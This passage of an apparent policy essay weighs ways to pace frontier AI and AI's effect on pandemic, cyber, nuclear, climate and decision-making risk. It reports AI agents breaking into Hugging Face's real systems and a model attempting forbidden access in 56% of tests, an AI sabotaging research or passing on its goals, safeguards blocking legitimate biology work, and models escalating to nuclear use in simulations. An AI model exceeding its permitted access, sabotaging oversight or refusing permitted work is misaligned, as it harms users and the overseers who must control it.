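According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a rule that only requires companies to withhold finished models from the public is not pacing, because they can keep building better ones internally. A limit on pace therefore has to restrict companies' internal work. About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the US government could impose such a limit.

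The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers, which would leave none for training. Companies would still earn money from existing models, and their engineers could keep making them cheaper to run. They might also stockpile training data for later. The AI Futures Project regards a pause as a stopgap until better rules are ready.

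A second option sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. A regulator would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research, because much of the work serves both purposes. The proposal would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its own models would then pay the full cost of work that its competitors could also use. But it might also keep its best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

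Minimum shares slow development without stopping it. In Gan's model, shares that leave 7.7% for capability research extend an 18-month period of very rapid progress to 30 months. The AI Futures Project's own criticism is that fixed shares add most of the extra time early. It would prefer to add the time later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research.

The third option, an alternative to minimum shares, is to let companies use an AI in their research only after a lag of at least, say, nine months from the end of its training. This resembles Amodei's waiting period but lasts much longer. The public would usually get a new model before its developer could use it to build a successor. The lag would also postpone the point at which an AI could sabotage research or pass its own goals on to the next model. The rule would slow development a great deal if models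 improve very fast, but only a little if they improve slowly, since nine-month-old models would then be nearly as useful as new ones.

The AI Futures Project thinks the best long-term option, if governments can run it well, is a limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over the coming period, and the company would have to stay below a set level, such as 1% a month. It could do so by slowing down, using safer methods or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Assessors would need to be competent and able to resist pressure from the companies. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule that applies equally to all companies.

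The suggested ceiling of 1% a month is very high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator requires the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project arrives at 1% by supposing that the rule could lower the 75% risk in its full-speed example to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. But if the rule stretched the same progress over 30 months and the companies used their full allowance, the total would be about 60%. A monthly ceiling therefore also needs a limit on total risk, or it could permit more danger simply because development took longer.

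The Institute for Progress proposes slowing AI development only if specific dangers appear, and influencing which technologies are developed first. The government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would shift its computing power and staff towards spreading existing AI more widely, making further automation safer or strengthening society's defences.

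Redirecting resources in this way would sacrifice fewer benefits if existing models still had much to offer. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could drive years of innovation and growth once there are enough data centres to run them. That is plausible for office work and software, but a cure for ageing may well require better models.

### If AI spreads slowly

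Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the frontier is the right place to act. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. A new method first has to become a useful product, and then people have to learn to use it and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, and took about 40 years to redesign their buildings and routines around them.

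Safety requirements slow adoption further in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which gives people time to find faults before they hand over important decisions to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that restricting powerful models would concentrate AI in a few companies, and that one leak could defeat the restrictions. To address dual use, they propose putting many defences closer to the point of attack. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but email providers and web browsers can block fraudulent messages and sites, whoever created them.

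The blogger Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people often adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. The argument from slow adoption is weaker still for AI research, because a developer can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as training ends. A model can also cause harm before it has any customers. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the pre-release model involved in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The attack did little damage, so it does not refute the normal-technology view, but it shows that slow adoption cannot prevent every kind of accident.

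The two sides are closer on policy than on forecasts. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, they agreed that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology, that strong AGI would not, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project hopes that sceptics will also accept a lag on the models used for AI research, because the rule would change little if progress is as gradual as sceptics expect. Supporters of pacing also have good reason to want resilience, but defences such as the sewage network take years to build, so relying on them alone is safe only if dangerous capabilities arrive slowly.

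## Does AI raise or lower the risk of pandemics and cyberattacks?

Binder's rule takes the background risk as given, but AI models already in use may be raising or lowering the risk of a pandemic or a major cyberattack. Researchers have measured these effects more closely in biology and computer security than in other areas, although most of their tests cover only one stage of an attack or a defence. An engineered pandemic could conceivably threaten humanity's survival, while people could probably rebuild after even a very destructive cyberattack.

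### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is how much access to AI increases a person's ability to do something, especially something harmful. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in biology through a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Participants had access to a well-equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could consult only the ordinary internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

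The participants received only safety training and had to work out for themselves how to do five laboratory tasks. Together, the tasks simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to estimate AI's effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it when they planned the trial. At the internet group's actual completion rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

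People with AI did get further through the work. About 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they took about six days less. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave good step-by-step instructions but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

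A small improvement at each step could still matter, because someone making a weapon has to get every step right. To use invented numbers, suppose a project has ten steps and a person has an 80% chance of managing each one. The chance of managing all ten is about 11%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 35%. The trial cannot confirm or exclude such an effect, since participants did not have to link the tasks into one project, obtain restricted materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models they tested are now more than a year old, and people have since had more practice at using AI.

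### What developers report about their newest models

Anthropic defines two levels of chemical and biological weapons risk from AI models. A CB-1 model could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and use them. A CB-2 model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

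Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic found it only modestly different from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses. The CB-1 classification is a precaution. Anthropic says it is hard to tell whether Mythos 5.1 passes that threshold, so it applies the protections as if it did. The classification therefore neither contradicts the trial nor shows that novices can now succeed.

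The evidence on Mythos 5.1 is mixed. The model scored 58% on a test of practical virology knowledge that includes images, while human experts averaged about 22%. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with its help gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models the top score, which is for insights comparable to a world-leading specialist's. Testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas, made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch, and presented guesses as established figures.

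If a knowledgeable user can correct a model's weakness, that weakness offers less protection against a state or a large organisation than against an amateur. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", and that its decision to place the model below CB-2 was much less clear than for earlier models.

The threshold has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the current one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears harder to meet. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that it depends heavily on labour-intensive tests with human experts. Such tests involve few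 people, and they disagree. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 was about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it a score of zero.

### AI on the side of biological defence

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help defenders. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

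No comparison group worked without AI, and the teams produced plans rather than resistant crops. If AI lets a general microbiologist do a plant pathologist's work, it may also let an attacker do specialist work without a specialist.

Hong and colleagues point out that AI has done better with trained researchers than it did with the novices in their study. One demonstration they cite is by Kyle Swanson and colleagues (2025), who used a group of AI agents to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. In laboratory tests, two of them bound better to recent variants while still binding strongly to the original virus. That is a useful start on a treatment, but the nanobodies still have to be shown to be safe and effective in people.

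If experts gain more from AI than novices do, defenders may benefit more for now, because far more trained biologists work on medicine than on weapons. But AI would help trained people working on weapons just as much, and a few of them could cause enormous harm.

Designing a vaccine faster shortens the wait for it only slightly. In January 2020, Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within about two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Clinical trials and manufacturing took most of the intervening time. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved about two days. To save months, AI would have to speed up trials and production, or governments would have to build factories before an outbreak.

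Early detection has a similar limit. On 30 and 31 December 2019, HealthMap and BlueDot, two services that automatically scan news and official notices, flagged the unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Human editors at ProMED, a network that reports outbreaks, sent a notice at almost the same time. The software had only a small advantage in speed, and governments did not act quickly enough on any of the warnings to contain the virus.

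DNA suppliers could stop an attacker earlier, and many use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins in ways that screening software often missed. Before publishing, they worked with the software's suppliers on an update, and the improved programs caught about 97% of the altered sequences most likely to keep their function. The team did not make the proteins, so the study does not show how many of the missed designs would have worked. In Anthropic's test of whether a model can get around DNA screening, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten viruses, but Anthropic doubts that the scores show much about whether the designs would work and plans to drop the test.

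Such a checkpoint can offset much of the help AI gives attackers. In the ten-step example, AI raised an attacker's chance of success from 11% to 35%. If screening stopped nine attempts in ten, the chance would fall to about 3.5%, below the original 11%. However, screening protects only where suppliers use it, and many countries do not require them to.

Safeguards on AI models can also hinder defenders. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85% because the safeguards were stopping legitimate work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The model still blocked requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology, which many vaccine and drug researchers need. Organisations whose work is hindered by Opus 5.5's safeguards can apply to a verification programme (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Opus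 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*). A large laboratory can probably manage the application more easily than a small one in a poor country, where an outbreak might begin.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

AI's offensive abilities are easier to measure in computer security, because a model can attempt the whole attack in a test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a test on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16.

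In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts. No model had solved that one before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company-network attack in three of ten, the same as Mythos Preview a month earlier. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of security tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Both newer models then beat the faster trend. The estimates for the best models are rough, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

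The simulated networks were easier targets than most real ones. The models started with access to the networks, which nobody was defending, and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, poorly defended companies once it is inside their networks, but does not claim to know how it would do against a good security team.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on harder software targets. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if, with the right tools and access, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found new flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them until it could run commands on the computer underneath. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. These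 results partly address the doubt about weak targets, but they come from OpenAI's own assessment. Breaking into a program is also only one part of attacking an organisation whose staff are watching for intruders.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's real systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later tested whether its models would do anything similar. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into forbidden systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra did so in none. Astra is better at attacking than Sol but was less inclined to attack without permission in these tests, so the risk of unauthorized attacks need not rise as much as a model's ability to attack.

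### Flaws that defenders have found and repaired

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. By early June they had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

The later totals are much larger. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. But the survey counted flaws that partners had found, and attackers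 can still use a flaw until someone repairs it.

Outsiders can partly track the repairs through open-source software. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that by 22 May, outside security firms had checked 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91%. The programs' maintainers, who are often volunteers, had received 1,596 reports and made 97 repairs. Anthropic blames the backlog on a shortage of people to check the findings. The 1,900 were probably not a random sample, so the remaining 21,119 may contain a much higher share of false alarms.

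By November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 of those findings since September, but only 15 of the fixes. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

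The count by VulnCheck, a security vendor, covers only part of the project. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without announcing it, and that these repairs do not appear in Anthropic's record. The 217 repairs are therefore a poor measure of everything Glasswing has achieved, but they are better evidence about open-source projects, which many companies and governments depend on and which often have few people to handle reports.

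The model's severity ratings are also often wrong. Of 27 flaws that received an entry in the standard public catalogue, Mythos Preview had rated eight as critical, but the maintainers and independent scorers agreed with only one of those ratings. Its ratings were too high for 13 of the 27 and too low for one. A maintainer who followed the model's ranking would spend time on minor flaws while more serious ones waited. In a survey of more than 80 US security leaders by Echo, a company that sells software security, 37% said their biggest obstacle to making their software supply more secure was finding more flaws than they could repair.

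AI can also help repair software, especially where an organisation controls its own code. Help Net Security reported that in one early test, Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a 200,000-line program in less than three hours, a job that took its predecessor more than 20. Such reports come from the developer and its customers, and give little information about whether the repairs caused new faults. But they suggest that the backlog could shrink if maintainers trusted AI with more of the work.

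### What decides the balance

Cheap attacks help people who previously lacked the money or skill to carry them out. Anthropic turned a known flaw in Linux, a widely used operating system, into a way to take full control of a machine in less than a day, for under $2,000 in computing costs. It also gave models 250 chances to exploit known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web programs. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 only twice. The test removed some of Firefox's other protections, and nobody has independently repeated it. But attackers often start with a known flaw too, because the repair a software company publishes shows them what was wrong.

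Help Net Security notes that finding a new flaw worth acting on still costs a few thousand dollars. The cost is the same for attackers and maintainers, but an attacker can then try an exploit to see whether it works, while a maintainer has to check the report and make sure the repair breaks nothing else.

The attacker also needs only one flaw. Suppose that a system has 100 serious flaws and that an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The table, again with invented numbers, shows how this chance changes as defenders repair more of the flaws and as AI makes the attacker better at searching.

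| Flaws left unrepaired | Attacker finds each with 2% chance | Attacker finds each with 4% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 98% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% |

If AI doubles the attacker's chance of finding each flaw, defenders have to repair half of the flaws to return to the original 87%. Repairing a few hundred out of many thousands would change very little, but defenders who repair nearly all of them become much safer, even against a stronger attacker. Each repair also protects everyone who installs it. Real systems have barriers between the first flaw and serious damage, so an attacker usually needs several successes in a row, as in the biological example.

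The best reason to expect AI to favour defenders in the long run is that companies could use it to check all new code before release, leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find. Deloitte Consulting, which tested Opus 5.5 before its release, reported that the model caught 72% of known bugs in code reviews at its lowest effort setting. Old software would remain a problem, particularly in hospitals and factories that cannot easily update their machines.

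In the meantime, the risk depends heavily on who has the best models. If defenders get a model six months before attackers have anything as good, they can use that time to repair flaws, but a flaw that takes a year to repair will still be exposed for six months. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's first result on the simulated network within about a month, so one company's restraint may give defenders less than six months.

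Developers have tried to lengthen that lead by restricting access. Anthropic redirects most cybersecurity requests from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 4.8. In October it set up three levels of access for approved security workers. Anthropic and the US government together vet the organisations at the least restricted level, which test systems such as power grids. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced security functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. It expects its safeguards to interrupt some legitimate defensive work at first. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic also avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks. He thinks this can give defenders some extra time but will not work for long.

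These counts don't show whether computers have become safer. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used only two. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, attackers may have had little use for them, or some attacks may have gone unnoticed. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the harm from actual attacks with the harm that would have occurred without AI. AI's effect on biological risk is even harder to measure, because catastrophic attacks are so rare that even a large change in their probability might go undetected for decades.

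A delay in AI development could give software maintainers time to repair known flaws. They already have more reports than they can handle, so time and staff for repairs would currently help them more than a model that is better at finding flaws. Governments could likewise use the extra years to build vaccine factories and extend DNA screening. A delay would do less good if defenders needed a more capable model to make the repairs.

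## Does AI raise or lower the risk from war, climate change and poor collective decisions?

The evidence on how AI affects war, climate change and collective decisions is thinner than the evidence on biology and computer security, because researchers can test an AI model on a simulated computer network but cannot run a trial of a nuclear war. They have measured how much electricity data centres use and how often AI forecasts come true, but the emissions that AI might save are a projection. Most claims about AI and war are arguments, supported only indirectly by a few experiments with simulated crises.

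### False alarms and decision time

On 5 October 1960, a US radar station in Greenland reported with 99.9% certainty that Soviet missiles were on their way. Its signals had bounced off the Moon, which was rising over Norway. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five approaching US missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not pass the warning on, because he thought a real first strike would involve many more. The political scientist Nathan Orlando uses both cases to argue that human judgement has repeatedly prevented disaster, according to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*.

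AI might prevent some of these errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier ones, or detect a failed sensor. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. These are projects and proposals, so they don't yet show that AI has reduced false alarms.

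AI could reduce false alarms without reducing the danger, because officials might trust the remaining alarms more. The tendency to accept a computer's judgement too readily is called automation bias. In an invented example, a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year and leaders have a one in 1,000 chance of launching in response, so the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1% a year. If AI cuts false alarms to one every ten years, but the chance of a launch after each one rises to one in 50, the risk doubles to 0.2% a year.

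AI could also change how long leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack. A Cold War missile could reach its target in less than 30 minutes, and Orlando says newer weapons may leave leaders as little as three minutes to decide. If AI analysed the radar data in seconds, leaders could spend more of that time thinking. But the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that AI may push both sides to react faster, which would make mistakes more likely.

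AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if no country put it into its nuclear forces. The United States uses the same satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If an enemy used AI to disable one of them during a conventional war, US leaders might think a nuclear strike was coming. AI that helped a country find a rival's hidden missiles or submarines could also be dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its weapons has a reason to use them early. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that AI predictions of an enemy launch could encourage pre-emptive strikes.

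Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader might not carry out a threat to retaliate, whereas an automated system would. Automating retaliation could deter an attack, but it would also remove people like Petrov who might recognise a false alarm. AI seems most likely to reduce the risk of war where it helps officials question a warning, and to increase it where it recommends or carries out a strike.

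### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. In each turn of the 21 games, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate accidents.

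In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited strikes. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, but used them in every game that had one. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

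The set-up encouraged boldness, because every game had a winner and in some scenarios the players were told that their opportunity might not come again. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and he stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had eight models recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied which real country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which gave about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

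Part of the difference between these two results comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. Payne's games also had rivals, deadlines and winners, which may account for much of the remaining difference. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real crisis.

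The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions about escalation. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once could pass on advice that the model would not repeat if asked again. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect countries' actual policies.

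Their test was also limited because the models had to choose from a fixed list that left out steps such as consulting allies, and no human experts answered the same questions. An earlier study that Jensen and colleagues cite did include national-security experts, and found that models could be more aggressive than the experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. None of these experiments measured whether a model's advice changes what a human leader does, which matters most if people keep the final decision.

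### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States agreed on this principle in November 2024, and India repeated its support at the United Nations in October 2026, as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

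The nuclear powers have been less willing to accept wider rules. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded human control over all nuclear command and communications, including any AI used in them. The resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, although each had promised to keep humans in charge of launch decisions.

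The promises are also vague. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, states do not agree on what human control means or how to put it into practice. For example, a president with three minutes to approve an AI's recommendation makes the final decision but has little chance to check the recommendation.

Conventional weapons have no binding limits of this kind either. About 100 countries wanted rules for weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, but in November 2026 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and governments agreed only to two more years of talks (Africanews, *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'*, 2026). Nuclear uses of AI are a low priority for the Pentagon at present, but it has already used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent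 operations in Iran, according to Paul Scharre and Michael Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026).

The race to develop AI could itself make war more likely. An earlier SIPRI study warned that competition for military AI could damage relations between nuclear powers even before any of them deployed it. If a government believed that a rival was about to gain an overwhelming advantage from superintelligence, it might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. This argument is based on how states have behaved in other rivalries, and nobody has measured how much the race raises the chance of war.

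Even if AI greatly raised the risk from nuclear war, it might add little to total existential risk. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over a century. If AI tripled that, it would add only about 0.2 percentage points, much less than most estimates of the risk from AI itself. But a nuclear war that humanity survived could still kill hundreds of millions of people, so AI's effect on global catastrophic risk could matter far more.

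### Electricity used and emissions avoided

The climate effects of AI are easier to measure, at least the harmful ones. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand and close to the 945 TWh the agency projected a year earlier.

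IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand rose by 17% in a year when world electricity demand rose by 3%. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that demand from AI-focused centres rose by about 50%. The totals above cover all data centres, including those that store files or stream films, so they overstate AI's own use.

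In the IEA's main scenario, emissions from this electricity could double by 2035 but would stay below 1.5% of the energy sector's total. The agency estimates that industry, transport and buildings could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035 if they widely adopted existing AI applications. That is nearly five times what it expects data centres to emit, and about 4% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes that the world's energy use now releases each year. Better control of heating, ventilation and air conditioning alone could save about 300 TWh.

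This estimate assumes, rather than predicts, that businesses and households will adopt the tools widely. The IEA lists major barriers to adoption and notes that the savings are not "a given", and Eco-Business reports that energy companies are still struggling to use AI. If the savings are proportional to adoption, about a fifth of the adoption assumed in the estimate would save as much as data centres emit. But lower costs could encourage people to use more energy. Self-driving cars, for example, might lead to more driving. Oil companies can also use AI to find and extract more fuel.

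AI will therefore probably have a modest effect on climate change over the next decade, whether it helps or harms, and the possible savings are larger than the possible harm. The savings in the estimate come from existing applications, so they do not depend on building more capable models. A breakthrough in cheap clean energy could save much more, but the estimate does not include one.

### How well AI predicts events

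Better forecasts could help governments prepare for wars, epidemics and economic crises. Researchers can measure forecasting skill by asking for probabilities before the outcome is known and scoring them afterwards. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

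Professional forecasters still narrowly beat the best bots in a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in early 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The AI company Lightning Rod reports a similar result from ForecastBench, a continuing public comparison. Human superforecasters still rank first there, but their lead over the best AI systems is no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the tournament, because Lightning Rod sells forecasting models and the human scores were set in 2024 on different questions.

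In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, people and bots answer about 50 questions each season. An AI system finished eighth out of 549 entrants in 2025, and an AI reportedly won in 2026. Luck matters more with so few questions, since chance affects an average of 50 scores about 2.4 times as much as an average of 297. Together, the results suggest that AI is close to the best humans at this kind of forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* expected AI to match them within about six months.

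These contests favour questions that have clear answers within a few months. Governments often need to forecast rarer and more distant outcomes, such as whether a treaty would prevent a war in 20 years. Nobody can yet score enough forecasts of that kind to find out whether AI is good at them. Governments also need to compare what would happen under different policies, but they can see only the result of the policy they choose.

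### AI that persuades

The same models can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. AI was reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them in advance and could win £1,000.

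AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier supporting experiments in which the amount of factual detail mattered more than the size of the model or how closely it tailored messages to each person, although another study found that tailoring helped.

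The experiments measured influence in written conversations, but a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. A persuasive answer can also be false. A health ministry could use AI to explain the benefits of a vaccine, and an opponent could use it to produce dozens of plausible objections faster than anyone could check them.

AI is ahead of experts at persuasion but still slightly behind the best humans at forecasting. These results do not show that it will make public decisions worse, because people can use persuasion to spread accurate forecasts as well as false claims. But listeners cannot judge an AI's accuracy from how convincing it sounds, whereas a forecaster's past scores provide some evidence. Governments could therefore gain by relying on AI advisers only where they can check the advisers' record.

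### Why better advice may change little

Accurate advice helps only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a disaster would cost a country $20 billion and the government could prevent the damage by spending $1 billion now. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 5%. A better forecast that raises the estimate from 3% to 8% should change the decision, but a rise from 10% to 15% should not, because the spending was already worthwhile.

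Decision-makers may also have different interests from the people who would suffer. A minister who gives the loss only a tenth of its real weight, because it would probably come after the next election, would find the spending worthwhile only if the chance of disaster exceeded 50%. Even an accurate forecast of 40% would not change that minister's decision. Climate policy has this problem. Scientists have predicted global warming fairly well for decades, but the countries that would have to cut emissions bear the costs while the whole world shares the benefits.

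War can happen despite good forecasts for a similar reason. Two governments may agree that an arms race is dangerous and still continue it because neither trusts the other to stop. AI could help them negotiate or check compliance, though they would still have to agree to inspections. Such help would address the distrust more directly than a better estimate of the danger would.

Many officials might also rely on the same few models. If those models shared a mistake, ministries and even rival governments could all make it at once, whereas independent human advisers might have disagreed.

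### What a delay at the frontier would postpone

Delaying more capable AI does less harm if existing systems can already provide much of the help. The table gives a rough judgement for the remedies discussed so far.

| Remedy | AI it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
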